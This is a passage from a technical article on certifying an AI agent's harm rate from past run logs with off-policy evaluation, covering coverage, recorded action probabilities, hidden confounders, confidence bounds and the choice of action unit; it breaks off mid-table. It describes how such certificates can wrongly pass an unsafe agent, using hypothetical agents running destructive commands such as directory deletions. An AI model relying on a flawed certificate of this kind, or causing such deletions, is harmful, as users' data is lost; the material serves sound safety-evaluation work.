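# Preconditions for certifying AI agents from logs: coverage, recorded action probabilities and hidden confounding

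## What a safety certificate from logs claims and the conditions it needs

A safety certificate from logs is a statistical claim, based on records of past runs, that an AI agent's rate of harm does not exceed a stated ceiling. It includes a stated chance that the claim is wrong. For example, a certificate might read "With 95% confidence, this agent causes harm in at most 5% of its runs." The agent being certified, called the target policy, is often not the agent that produced the records, called the logging policy. A company may want to estimate how much harm to expect from a new model, a rewritten prompt or a looser permission setting before deploying it. The statistical tools come from off-policy evaluation, a part of reinforcement learning that uses data from one decision rule to estimate how another would perform.

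These tools give a valid answer only if three conditions hold. The log must contain the risky actions that the target policy would take (coverage). The analyst must know the probability with which the logging policy took each action (the action's propensity). There must also be no hidden confounder, which is an unrecorded factor that influenced both the action and the harm.

### Agents and their logs

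A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. The software around the model, called the harness, draws a token at random from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The text the model receives at a given moment is its context. Simon Willison, a software developer, defines an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Some of the tokens spell out a tool call, such as a database query or a shell command. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Because tokens are drawn at random, the same agent with the same context may delete a directory in one run and leave it alone in the next. Off-policy evaluation depends on this randomness because it allows an old agent's log to contain choices that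 a new agent would make more often.

A trajectory is the record of one run. The AI developer Anthropic includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in the trajectory, but treats the outcome separately. For example, a flight-booking agent may say at the end of its transcript that it booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A certificate about harm requires the outcome. It also requires the action probabilities (propensities), which a plain transcript does not contain.

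The obvious alternative to using logs is to run the new agent and observe it, but this costs money and can cause irreversible side effects, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, a framework for approving changes to deployed agents, add that a live trial exposes users to the risk being assessed, and that separate tests may not match deployment. Logs already exist, but they contain only the fields their designer chose to keep. Liu and colleagues also treat the logging policy as unknown, since one dataset may mix several models, prompts and versions.

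### The weighting identity

For example, a coding agent might choose once per run between a destructive command, such as deleting a directory, and a safe alternative. The log holds 10,000 runs, and the ceiling is 5%. The counts below are expected values.

| | Destructive command | Safe choice | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy's probability | 2% | 98% | |
| Target policy's probability | 10% | 90% | |
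| Harm after this choice | 30% | 1% | |
| Logged runs | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Harmful logged runs | 60 | 98 | 158 |
| Importance weight | 5 | 0.918 | |
| Weighted harmful runs | 300 | 90 | 390 |

The logging policy's harm rate is 1.58%. The target policy takes the destructive option five times as often, so each logged destructive run counts as five. This factor is the importance weight, the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's. It is 0.10/0.02 = 5 for destructive runs and 0.90/0.98 = 0.918 for the rest. The weighted harmful runs add up to 390 in 10,000, or 3.9%, which equals the target policy's harm rate of 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01.

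The general argument takes a few lines. Let $x$ be the agent's input, $a$ its action, and $Y$ equal 1 if harm followed and 0 if not. Let $\mu(a \mid x)$ be the logging policy's true probability of the action, $\hat\mu(a \mid x)$ the propensity in the record, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ the target policy's probability. The weight is $W = \pi/\hat\mu$, and its product with $Y$ has the average

$$E[WY] = \sum_x p(x) \sum_{a:\,\mu(a \mid x)>0} \mu(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\hat\mu(a \mid x)}\,E[Y \mid x, a].$$

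If the propensities are correct, $\hat\mu$ equals $\mu$ and the two cancel:

$$= \sum_x p(x) \sum_{a:\,\mu(a \mid x)>0} \pi(a \mid x)\,E[Y \mid x, a].$$

If coverage holds, the restriction under the sum makes no difference, because every action with $\pi > 0$ also has $\mu > 0$:

$$= \sum_x p(x) \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,E[Y \mid x, a].$$

$E[Y \mid x, a]$ is still the average harm in the runs with input $x$ where the logging policy chose $a$. If there is no hidden confounder, it equals the average harm that would follow from taking $a$ in every run with input $x$, and the last line equals the target policy's harm rate.

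Each condition can fail without any sign in the calculation. Suppose the logging policy never ran the destructive command. The log then holds only safe choices, each with a weight of 0.9, so the weighted average is 0.9% while the true harm rate is still 3.9%. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that missing coverage can only push the weighted average down. This was acceptable for their purpose, a lower limit on reward, but underestimating harm is dangerous. Weighting the harmless runs instead and subtracting the result from one gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 10.9%, which counts every unlogged action as harmful. Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, shows that a log alone cannot support a less pessimistic figure. When coverage is missing, it is possible to certify that a new policy beats the old one if and only if the new policy still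 wins after every unlogged action receives the worst possible reward.

Wrong propensities bias the estimate by making the weights wrong. If the log records a 4% probability for the destructive command when the true probability is 2%, the weight on those runs drops from 5 to 2.5 and the estimated harm rate from 3.9% to 2.4%. Even a cautious upper limit (the empirical Bernstein bound, described below) is then about 3.2%, so the agent passes with a certified limit below its actual harm rate.

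As an example of a hidden confounder, suppose that half the directories have a backup and that a terminal banner shows which, but the log omits the banner. The logging policy deleted in 3% of the runs with a backup and 1% of those without, or 2% overall. Harm followed 10% of the deletions with a backup and 90% of those without. Three quarters of the logged deletions had a backup, so the logged harm rate after a deletion is 30%, as in the table. If the target policy ignores the banner and deletes in 10% of all runs, its harm rate is 5.9%, which is above the ceiling, but the estimate from the log stays at 3.9% however many runs are added. If the harness had stored the actual probabilities of 3% and 1% when each action was drawn, the weights on the deletions would have been 3.3 and 10, and the estimate 5.9%. A propensity that accounts for the agent's whole input can therefore correct confounding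 that comes through that input, provided the target policy's probabilities are also right, but not confounding that enters elsewhere, such as through a person who vetoes some commands. Sensitivity analysis can show how strong any remaining unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn the certificate.

The derivation also assumes that future runs resemble the logged ones. Zhao and colleagues divide this into two assumptions, that only the declared change occurs and that nothing in the system reacts to it before it takes effect. An agent whose prompt announces a new safety gate violates the second assumption.

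### Runs with many steps

Real agents take many actions per run, and the identity carries over with a product of ratios. If $h_t$ is everything that went before action $a_t$, including the latest observation, the weight of a run with $T$ actions is

$$W = \frac{\pi(a_1 \mid h_1)}{\mu(a_1 \mid h_1)} \times \frac{\pi(a_2 \mid h_2)}{\mu(a_2 \mid h_2)} \times \cdots \times \frac{\pi(a_T \mid h_T)}{\mu(a_T \mid h_T)}.$$

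The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. The environment's probabilities are the same whichever agent acts, so they cancel in the ratio. Most of the method's appeal is that nobody has to model how a file system or a customer responds.

When a run has several steps, the three conditions have to hold at every step, and the weights can span a much wider range. If an agent faced ten decisions like the one in the example and chose the destructive command each time, the run's weight would be 5 to the tenth power, almost ten million. Such a run will almost never appear in a log of 10,000 runs, but it still affects any bound that depends on the largest possible weight.

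### From an estimate to a certificate

The 3.9% is an estimate, and another 10,000 runs would have given a somewhat different figure. A certificate needs an upper limit that is rarely below the true value. Several methods give such a limit, all by adding a margin to the estimate. In the formulas, $n$ is the number of runs, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error, $V$ is the variance of $WY$ (0.157 here) and $b$ is the largest possible value of $WY$ (5 here).

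| Bound | Margin | Upper limit at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | $1.645\sqrt{V/n}$ | 4.6% |
| Empirical Bernstein | $\sqrt{2V\ln(2/\delta)/n} + 7b\ln(2/\delta)/(3(n-1))$ | 5.4% |
| Hoeffding | $b\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ | 10.0% |

With a ceiling of 5%, the agent passes under the normal approximation but not under the empirical Bernstein or Hoeffding bounds. The normal approximation assumes that the average of the weighted outcomes follows a bell curve, which becomes true as runs accumulate but isn't guaranteed at any particular number of runs. In the example, 300 of the 390 weighted harms come from 60 runs. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would be about as informative as the log, is still some 7,500, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. The empirical Bernstein and Hoeffding bounds hold for any distribution within the stated range,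 provided the runs are independent. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the observed variance, and the range affects it much less because the term with $b$ shrinks as $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the proportions in the log stayed the same, the empirical Bernstein limit would drop below 5% at about 16,500 runs and the Hoeffding limit at about 310,000. Someone judging a certificate should therefore ask which bound its author used and whether the author chose it before seeing the result.

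Thomas and colleagues introduced limits of this kind to off-policy evaluation. Earlier methods for sequential decisions gave estimates with no statement of confidence. Their first test was mountain car, a toy problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, with 20 steps per run and 100,000 runs. The quantity being estimated lay between 0 and 1, and the weighted average was 0.191. The largest weighted return in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was about $10^{9.4}$, and the 95% lower limits were −5,831,000 with Hoeffding and −129,703 with empirical Bernstein. Their own inequality gave 0.154. It caps every weighted return at a threshold, chosen on a separate twentieth of the data, and applies the empirical Bernstein argument to the capped returns. Capping can only lower the mean, so the lower limit stays valid.

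That last step again errs in the wrong direction for harm, because capping the weights on harmful runs lowers the estimated harm rate and can push the upper limit below the true rate. Capping is safe only when it is applied to the harmless runs and the result is subtracted from one. In the running example, switching to the harmless runs raises the empirical Bernstein limit from 5.4% to 5.7% before any capping. That seems a small increase for a limit that also remains valid when coverage is missing.

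Thomas and colleagues also tested their method on advertising, using a simulator trained on data from a large company's website. There were two classes of advertisement and 20 steps per visitor, and the new policy raised the click rate per step from about 0.38% to 0.43%. They needed 2 million trajectories to establish with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. This was feasible because the site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. Certifying an improvement is much harder for an agent with 10,000 logged runs and far more than two possible actions.

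Wang gives a lower limit on the number of logged runs needed when the action probabilities are known, which limits how much a better bound could help. Let $K^*$ be the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of logs to any distribution with the same action probabilities in which the new policy is no better than the old one. This divergence measures how quickly data can distinguish two distributions. Any procedure with error probability at most $\delta$ then needs at least $\ln(1/\delta)/K^*$ runs on average, whatever estimator it uses. The same reasoning applied to a 5% ceiling gives a minimum of about 6,200 runs in the running example. So the 10,000 runs contain enough information in principle, and the failure to certify is partly due to the bound.

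Wang's procedure starts with an imaginary stake of one unit and bets on each logged run at odds that would be fair or unfavorable if the new policy were no improvement. It issues a certificate once the stake has grown by a factor of $1/\delta$ (twentyfold when $\delta$ is 5%). On small test problems, its median waiting time was 1.13 to 1.64 times the floor. Certificates in the style of the 2015 method, and others built on empirical Bernstein bounds, needed 9 to 52 times as many runs or failed. When coverage is too poor, $K^*$ is zero, and no sound procedure can certify more often than its permitted error rate.

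### Tests that may return no certificate

An agent can be safe even when the upper limit is above the ceiling. In the example, the agent meets the stated standard, but two of the three bounds fail to establish this. A sound procedure must therefore be able to return no result. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, describes a second method, which already allows this. The user sets a performance floor and an error probability $\delta$, and the algorithm returns a policy below the floor with probability at most $\delta$. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) traces a line from this early work to the Seldonian algorithms of 2019, which let a user state a constraint directly, for example that the probability of harm should be at most 5%, and return a solution only when there is enough evidence.

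Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the Seldonian scheme to language models. They split the data in two, train a candidate model on one part, and use the other only for a safety test. In the test, they compute an upper limit on the candidate's expected harmfulness and use it to decide whether to release the candidate or return "No Solution Found". The test needs separate data because training searches through many versions of the model, and the one that looks safest on the training data scores well partly by luck. Their main test uses Student's t-distribution, so it has the same weakness as the normal approximation. They also give a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality.

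*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) describes a certification procedure that can abstain. It compares 24 configurations of language models (six models, two system prompts, two sampling settings) and aims to guarantee a floor for each, meaning a score that at least nine tenths of its answers reach. The procedure uses a sample of 4,000 prompts to propose the floors. It then tests each floor on a fresh sample of 2,500 by counting how many scores fall below it, with a correction for the number of tests. It picks the configuration with the highest floor that passed, and abstains if none passed or if the highest is below a preset minimum. It abstained in 2.4% of 500 repetitions. The guarantee covers scores from a fixed jury of three language models. It does not cover harm to people, and Shihab and colleagues state that drawing conclusions about harm from the scores needs separate evidence.

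Because the test can abstain, its error rate is easy to misread. Haroon and Fleming (2026) point out in *Certified Safety Curation* that their guarantee bounds the probability that a certificate is issued and is wrong, not the share of issued certificates that are wrong. If a developer submits a hundred unsafe agents to a test with a 5% error rate, about five may pass, and all of those certificates will be false. A reader who sees the certificates but not the number of attempts can't tell how far to trust them.

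### Certificates that need fewer conditions

All three conditions are necessary when a certificate for a new agent comes from reweighting an old agent's log. Certifying the old agent itself requires none of them, because its runs need no reweighting, but it does require correct harm labels and runs that are independent and representative of future use. For example, 158 harmful runs in 10,000 give a 95% upper limit on the harm rate of about 1.8% from the exact binomial distribution, or 2.8% from Hoeffding's inequality. Tests that generate fresh output from the new agent, as Chittepu and colleagues and Shihab and colleagues do, have the same requirements. These tests involve running the new agent, which is tolerable when its output goes to a scoring program and less so when it goes to a production database.

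Haroon and Fleming certify a set of training data. They draw 200 trajectories at random, label each as over or under a safety budget, and bound the unsafe share of the trajectories selected for training. Because they drew the sample themselves, the logging policy's behaviour is irrelevant. But the certificate does not cover the policy that results from training.

Randomization by the experimenter can replace the model's own action probabilities. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) flip a fair coin at each eligible point in a run to decide whether a proposed tool call goes to review or straight to execution. The probability is known to be one half, and nothing unrecorded can have influenced the coin flip. If the coverage requirement is met, the data support conclusions about other rules for when to review, but only for the same agent. A stricter gate that only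 stops runs is even easier to evaluate. The new system behaves like the old one until the stop, so Zhao and colleagues can replay the log without reweighting, if it records when in the run the harm occurred.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, don't need propensities even to certify a new model. They reduce each transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent holds write permission, and estimate from the log how each type of tool call changes those facts. A filter then blocks some calls in some situations. The certificate bounds the harm rate of the worst agent that could operate behind the filter, so it doesn't depend on how often a particular agent would choose each call. Coverage is still essential, because where a combination of situation and call has too few logged examples,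 the calculation assumes the worst outcome the call could have. This keeps the certificate valid but may make the bound too loose to use. In their file-system sandbox, seven controllers caused no unsafe outcome in 1,050 runs.

An assumption about the list of facts replaces the ban on hidden confounders. Once the listed facts and the action are fixed, nothing else in the transcript may affect what happens next. A list that omits whether a directory has a backup violates this assumption, so the existence of a backup is again a hidden confounder.

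## Deciding what counts as one action

In the running example, the agent chose once per run between a destructive command and a safe alternative. A language model makes that choice by drawing a sequence of tokens, which form a message, and the harness parses part of the message as a tool call such as `rm -rf build`. Every formula so far contains the probability of "the action", which could mean a token, the whole message or the tool call. The choice of action unit determines how much data the certificate needs and whether its estimate is correct.

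| Action unit | Where its probability comes from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The model computes it at every draw | A run has thousands of tokens, and the product of their ratios varies too much to use |
| Whole message | Product of its token probabilities | The same product, and almost no message ever recurs |
| Tool call with its arguments | Sum over all reasoning and token sequences that lead to the call | Software that parses the call may rewrite it before it reaches the log |
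| Class of tool calls ("deletes files") | Sum over all calls in the class, usually estimated by drawing the model again | Calls in one class may differ in how much harm they do |
| Decision point in the surrounding software | The code or random number generator that makes the decision | Most software decides deterministically, so the log holds no alternatives |

Decision points in software, such as the coin flip Sawarni and colleagues use to select tool calls for review, are the easiest to handle. But a log of such decisions gives no information about a new model unless the software also chose at random which model handled each run.

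The other units depend on a record of the model's output, and the natural entry in that record is one model call. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for training agents inside their production harness, stores the exact prompt and response tokens of each call. It keeps the calls separate because the harness builds every prompt afresh, summarizes old context and starts subagents, so a run often has no single continuous token history. In the paper's coding experiments, only 36% of runs formed one continuous sequence, and the average run broke into 2.4 pieces. A run's weight therefore needs a factor for every call, including the subagents' calls, and each factor must use the prompt that the model actually received. Some training frameworks join the calls into one sequence by replacing parts of later prompts, but He and colleagues point out that this changes the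 context from which the model sampled its next response.

### Why products over tokens fail

Suppose that the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. Over $L$ tokens, the log weight then has variance $L\sigma^2$ and is roughly normal, which makes the weight log-normal. When coverage holds, the average weight is exactly 1, and this fixes the mean of the log weight at $-L\sigma^2/2$. It follows that

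$$E[W^2] = e^{L\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{effective share of the sample} = \frac{(E[W])^2}{E[W^2]} = e^{-L\sigma^2}.$$

If $\sigma = 0.1$, the two policies typically differ by about 10% on each token. For a 300-token action, the effective sample size is then $e^{-3}$, or 5%, of the number of logged runs, so a log of 10,000 runs is equivalent to about 500. For a 2,000-token run, the fraction is $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion, so an effective sample of 100 would require about 50 billion runs.

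A standard deviation of 0.1 is not a pessimistic guess. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with slightly updated copies of itself during training. Across 217,454 responses, the spread of the log weight was 0.0304 per token and grew with the square root of the length, as independence predicts. Even at that spread, the effective sample is only 16% of the runs at 2,000 tokens and 0.01% at 10,000. Separate models differ much more. Liu and colleagues measured maximum log ratios of 18 to 35 for whole runs, depending on the benchmark, when the new agent took a random action half the time. Those are factors of roughly $10^8$ to $10^{15}$. When they ranked agents of varying quality by ordinary importance weighting, the ranking correlated negatively with the true one in five of six comparisons.

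The log-normal calculation also underestimates extreme weights. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, on two software engines. A factor measuring how far the engines disagreed about a token averaged 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that heavy tails pushed the effective sample size below 0.5 three training steps earlier than a normal distribution predicts. Importance weighting stopped working at that same step.

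In a harm certificate, this failure usually makes the agent look safer than it is. In the 2,000-token case the median weight is $e^{-10}$, about 0.00005, so nearly every run adds almost nothing to the average, which depends on a few enormous weights that the log probably lacks. In most logs of 10,000 such runs, the average weight would be below one half, and the estimated harm rate would shrink with it. An average weight far below 1 is therefore a warning sign. The effective sample size computed from the log is a weaker warning sign, because it cannot fall below 1 and is too high when the runs with the largest weights are missing.

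Recording when harm occurred can reduce the number of ratios the analyst has to multiply. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a cumulative ratio, which multiplies the ratios only up to the token in question. Similarly, if harm occurs at token 300 of a 2,000-token run, the analyst needs only the first 300 ratios, since nothing the agent did afterwards could have caused it. When missing coverage requires the analyst to weight the harmless runs instead, each run needs all its ratios, because it counts as harmless only once it has ended.

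### Turn-level ratios from training research

Some research on training agents now uses turns instead of tokens as the basic unit, where a turn is everything the model writes before the environment responds. *Turn-PPO* (2025) treats each turn as one action, and *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) uses turn-level ratios to train agents to imitate expert runs. Grouping tokens into turns does not by itself reduce variance, because the exact ratio for a turn is still the product of its token ratios.

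Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, avoid the large products by taking the $L$-th root, where $L$ is the number of tokens in the turn:

$$w_{\text{turn}} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{\pi(y_t \mid h_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid h_t)}\right)^{1/L}.$$

This kept training stable where token-level methods collapsed, but it is not an importance weight. If the destructive command in the running example takes 20 tokens, the correct weight of 5 becomes $5^{1/20} = 1.08$. With the same root applied to the safe choices, the estimated harm rate is 1.63%, close to the old agent's 1.58% and well below the new agent's true rate of 3.9%. *VESPO* (2026) shows more generally that, as the length grows, weighting by such a root returns the old policy's distribution. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) bounds the error when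 the two policies are close. That bound is often enough for a small training update, but we can't assume the policies are close when certifying a new model.

### Merging strings into classes

A coarser unit reduces variance only if it ignores the exact string the model wrote. In the failed training run that Li and colleagues examined, the ratios varied most on formatting tokens, which mattered little to the model's reasoning. An analyst who cares about deletions would want to ignore both those tokens and the difference between `rm -rf build` and `find build -delete`.

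The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of all strings in it. One logged string doesn't reveal this sum: a particular message containing a deletion may have a probability of $10^{-40}$ in a situation where the model deletes something 2% of the time. The right weight for a class $c$ is the ratio of two sums,

$$w(x,c) = \frac{\sum_{a \in c} \pi(a \mid x)}{\sum_{a \in c} \mu(a \mid x)}.$$

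Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, call this a marginal importance weight. It equals the average of the individual weights over the strings the logging policy writes within the class. They prove that it never gives a higher variance than the individual weights. In simulations with 10,000 records, the mean squared error of ordinary weighting was 1.4 times that of their method when there were 10 possible actions, and 12 times when there were 5,000.

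Merging is valid in two cases: when all the strings in a class have the same effect, or when both policies choose among them in the same proportions. For a class of two actions $a$ and $b$ with harm rates $q_a$ and $q_b$, their bias formula reduces to

$$\text{bias} = \mu(c)\,\mu(a \mid c)\,\mu(b \mid c)\,(q_a - q_b)(w_b - w_a),$$

which is zero if either the harm rates or the individual weights are equal.

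Suppose that in the running example, deleting a scratch directory causes harm 10% of the time and deleting a project directory 70%. Two thirds of the old agent's deletions hit scratch directories, so its deletions cause harm 30% of the time overall, as before. The new agent still deletes in 10% of runs, but three quarters of its deletions hit project directories. Its true harm rate is therefore 6.4%, above the 5% ceiling. With a single class for deletions, the weight is 5 and the estimate stays at 3.9%. The formula gives the full difference of 2.5 percentage points: $0.02 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times (0.10 - 0.70) \times (11.25 - 1.875) = -0.025$. Splitting the class removes the bias, but the largest weight rises from 5 to 11.25 and applies to about 67 logged runs.

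Merging actions into a class also relaxes the coverage condition, because the class is covered if any one of its members could have appeared in the log. This helps when the members are equivalent. Otherwise, a command that the old agent could never have issued can count as covered because the agent could have issued a milder one in the same class.

Most work on marginal weights aims for a small mean squared error rather than a valid upper limit. Saito and Joachims found the smallest error when they left out some of the information that distinguished actions, which introduced bias but lowered variance. A certificate's margin allows for variance but not for this bias. The same caution applies to *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023), whose method learns its description of the actions from logged rewards. When harm is rare, the log contains few examples from which to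 learn that two similar commands differ.

In a run with many steps, "the same effect" includes the effect on the agent's later behaviour. Two deletion commands that remove the same files can print different output, which the agent will read before its next step.

### Estimating a class's probability

Nobody can list every string that deletes a file, but an analyst who still has the old model can estimate the probability of deletion by restoring the logged context, drawing new responses and counting how many delete a file. With $M$ draws and a true probability $p$, the relative standard error is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(pM)}$. If $p$ is 2%, this is $7/\sqrt{M}$, which is 50% with 196 draws and 10% with 4,900. With 100 draws, there is a 13% chance of seeing no deletions, which would make the weight infinite. Drawing 4,900 responses for each of 10,000 logged runs requires 49 million generations.

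An analyst who needs only the harm rate, and not each run's probability, can use fewer draws. The weight contains $1/\mu$, and the number of draws until the logged class comes up again averages exactly $1/\mu$, so using this count instead leaves the estimate unbiased. A deletion takes 50 draws on average, but only 2% of the logged runs contain one, and a safe choice takes barely more than one draw, so the whole log takes about 20,000. However, the variance of the weighted outcomes rises from 0.157 to about 0.30, and at each further decision the squared weight of a rare class roughly doubles again. The weights also lose their upper limit, so the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds no longer apply directly. The new model's probability is in the numerator, where unbiased errors average out, and a hundred draws per run are enough to estimate it.

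Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe a way to get a more precise estimate from the same number of samples in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. Their method uses the next-token probabilities that the model already computes, along with a running guess of how likely the finished text is to fall in the class whose probability is being estimated. At each token, it replaces the actual change in this guess with the average change over all possible next tokens. If the guess were perfect, the variance of the estimate would be zero. In tests estimating how often a detector would flag watermarked text, the method reduced the variance by a median of 36%. For rare events, the median gain over an existing importance-sampling method was 12%.

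### One text, several token sequences

A text can usually be split into tokens in more than one way. In an example from He and colleagues, a model drew the word "having" as "h" and "aving", but the tokenizer later split it into "hav" and "ing". The model gives the two sequences different probabilities, so anyone who re-tokenizes a saved transcript may compute the probability of a sequence the model did not draw. The probability of the text itself is the sum over all the ways of splitting it. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) cites a proof that this sum is hard to compute, and measurements in which including the alternatives usually changed the log probability by less than half a percent. For a message with a log probability of −150, half a percent is 0.75, which changes the probability by about a factor of two, although part of this should cancel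 in the ratio.

Tokenizing ordinary text again rarely changes its tokens. Dong and Qin tested this on 2,048 responses from each of four models in three settings. At most 5.2% of responses and 0.08% of tokens changed in any setting. Tool calls are more troublesome because parsing a call and writing it out again can change the text itself, as it did in all nine cases that Dong and Qin constructed. According to He and colleagues, the software that parses tool calls may also repair invalid syntax before it passes the response to the harness. If the model would almost never have written the repaired call, the call's computed probability would be far too low.

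The remedy is to save the tokens as the model draws them. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes an option, `return_token_ids`, that makes this open-source inference engine return the tokens of the prompt and the response. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* makes it a rule in training never to re-encode tokens after decoding them. Following this rule is not always possible, because a provider's interface may return only text or structured tool calls, as *Polar* (2026) notes. In that case, defining actions as classes of calls works better than defining them as exact strings, since `{"path":"build"}` belongs to the same class with or without a space after the colon. Classes are also the practical choice when the old and new models tokenize text differently, because the token-by-token ratio is then meaningless.

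### Reasoning before a tool call

Many models write private reasoning before they act. Let $z$ be the reasoning and $a$ the tool call that follows. The model's probability of producing both is $\mu(z \mid x)\,\mu(a \mid x, z)$, and there are two valid ways to use it. One treats the reasoning as part of the action and includes its probability in the weight. This can add thousands of tokens to the product, with the consequences described above. The other averages the reasoning out:

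$$P_\mu(a \mid x) = \sum_z \mu(z \mid x)\,\mu(a \mid x, z).$$

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this sum from the probability that the model gives the same answer without thinking first, so switching the reasoning off to save computation gives the wrong number. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) writes the sum as an average over sampled reasoning. It can therefore be estimated by sampling several pieces of reasoning, computing the probability of the call after each, and taking the mean. For a class such as "deletes files", each sample can contribute the probability of choosing the deletion tool instead of a yes or no, provided that the tool's name alone determines whether a call belongs to the class.

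If the weights compare only the probabilities of the call that follows the logged reasoning, they miss any change in the reasoning itself. Suppose both agents delete a directory 40% of the time after planning a clean-up and never otherwise. The old agent plans a clean-up in 5% of runs and the new one in 25%, which gives the usual deletion rates of 2% and 10%. Both agents behave identically after any given piece of reasoning, so every weight is 1 and the estimate is 1.58%, the old agent's harm rate. A certificate based on this estimate would apply to an agent that reasons like the old model and acts like the new one.

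Averaging out the reasoning is valid only if the reasoning affects later steps only through the tool call. Some harnesses delete earlier reasoning from the context and others keep it. If it is kept, two runs with the same tool call can continue differently because their reasoning differed, so the reasoning has to be counted as part of the action. Reasoning can also contain information missing from the rest of the log, which a later section discusses.

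### Methods that avoid string probabilities

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) estimates a new model's quality without any token probabilities. A group of small language models scores both old responses that have human labels and new responses that don't. The average score of the new responses is a first estimate. To correct it, the method represents the meaning of each prompt and response as a vector. It then uses optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another with the least total movement, to weight the old responses so that they resemble the new ones. The correction is the weighted average of the small models' errors on the old responses.

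The method requires old and new responses to overlap in the space of these vectors, which is easier to satisfy than overlap between exact strings. It also assumes that the scoring error changes smoothly, so that examples with similar vectors have similar errors. This is doubtful for harmful actions. For example, `rm -rf ./build` and `rm -rf /build` are similar as text but may delete very different things. Liu and colleagues raise a related objection to standard semantic representations, which is that two observations that differ only by a negation can have similar vectors but lead to different futures.

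Xiang and colleagues tested the method by estimating a model's win rate in human preferences between chatbot answers. Its average error ranged from 1 to 10 percentage points across two benchmarks. The alternatives in their main experiments did worse, including importance weighting with estimated ratios, which was off by 26 to 41 points. The method's own errors are still large next to a 5% ceiling on harm. Their theory shows that the estimate converges on the truth as data accumulate, but it doesn't give an upper limit with a stated chance of error. Convergence can also be slow. If the examples vary along five independent directions, halving the main error term takes 32 times as many labels. The method covers single responses and requires output from the new model, which for an agent with several steps means running it or simulating its environment.

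Liu and colleagues simulate agents in a learned model of the environment and rank them without knowing the old agent's action probabilities. The correlation with the true ranking averaged 0.82, but they don't claim that the estimated values are accurate and give no bound on the error.

### Choosing the unit from the harm

What counts as one action should depend on the harm named in the certificate. The analyst finds the point in the run at which that harm becomes possible, such as when a command executes or an email leaves the system, and groups the agent's possible outputs at that point by what they would do. The grouping rule may use the call and the state of the system before the call, but not the outcome, and the analyst should fix the rule before seeing the estimate. A group needs splitting if two of its outputs could differ in their chance of harm and the new agent may favour one of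 them more than the old agent did, but any further splitting only adds variance.

For lost data, a suitable class might be "deletes files outside the scratch directory", split by whether a backup exists. For leaked secrets, the class has to depend on what the message contains and who receives it rather than on the tool's name, because the same email function sends both harmless messages and passwords.

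Steps that can't cause the harm directly still need weights if they change what the agent does later. Suppose a run has 40 tool calls and the log ratios of their classes vary independently. If each log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 67% of the actual size, but at 0.3 it is only about 3%. In the second case the analyst can look for a coarser grouping, but it must pass the same test for equal effects.

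Sometimes no such grouping exists. If the harm is bad medical advice or a misleading summary, small changes in wording can determine whether it occurs, so the only safe unit is the whole message. The product of token ratios then makes the old log nearly useless for evaluating a substantially different model, so it is better to generate new answers and score them, as Chittepu and colleagues do.

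## Recording the probability with which each action was drawn

Whether the action is a token, a tool call or a class of calls, its probability depends on the distribution from which the software drew each token. This distribution often differs from the one the model computed, because the inference engine (the software that runs the model) rescales some probabilities and sets others to zero before it draws. The engine may report the probability from before or after these changes, and an analyst who confuses the two gets the wrong importance weights.

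### From raw scores to a drawn token

For each token $i$ in its vocabulary, the model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit. With no other settings, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Several settings can change this distribution. vLLM applies them in the following order.

| Step | What it does to token $i$ |
|---|---|
| Allowed tokens and banned words | Sets $z_i$ to $-\infty$ if the token is forbidden |
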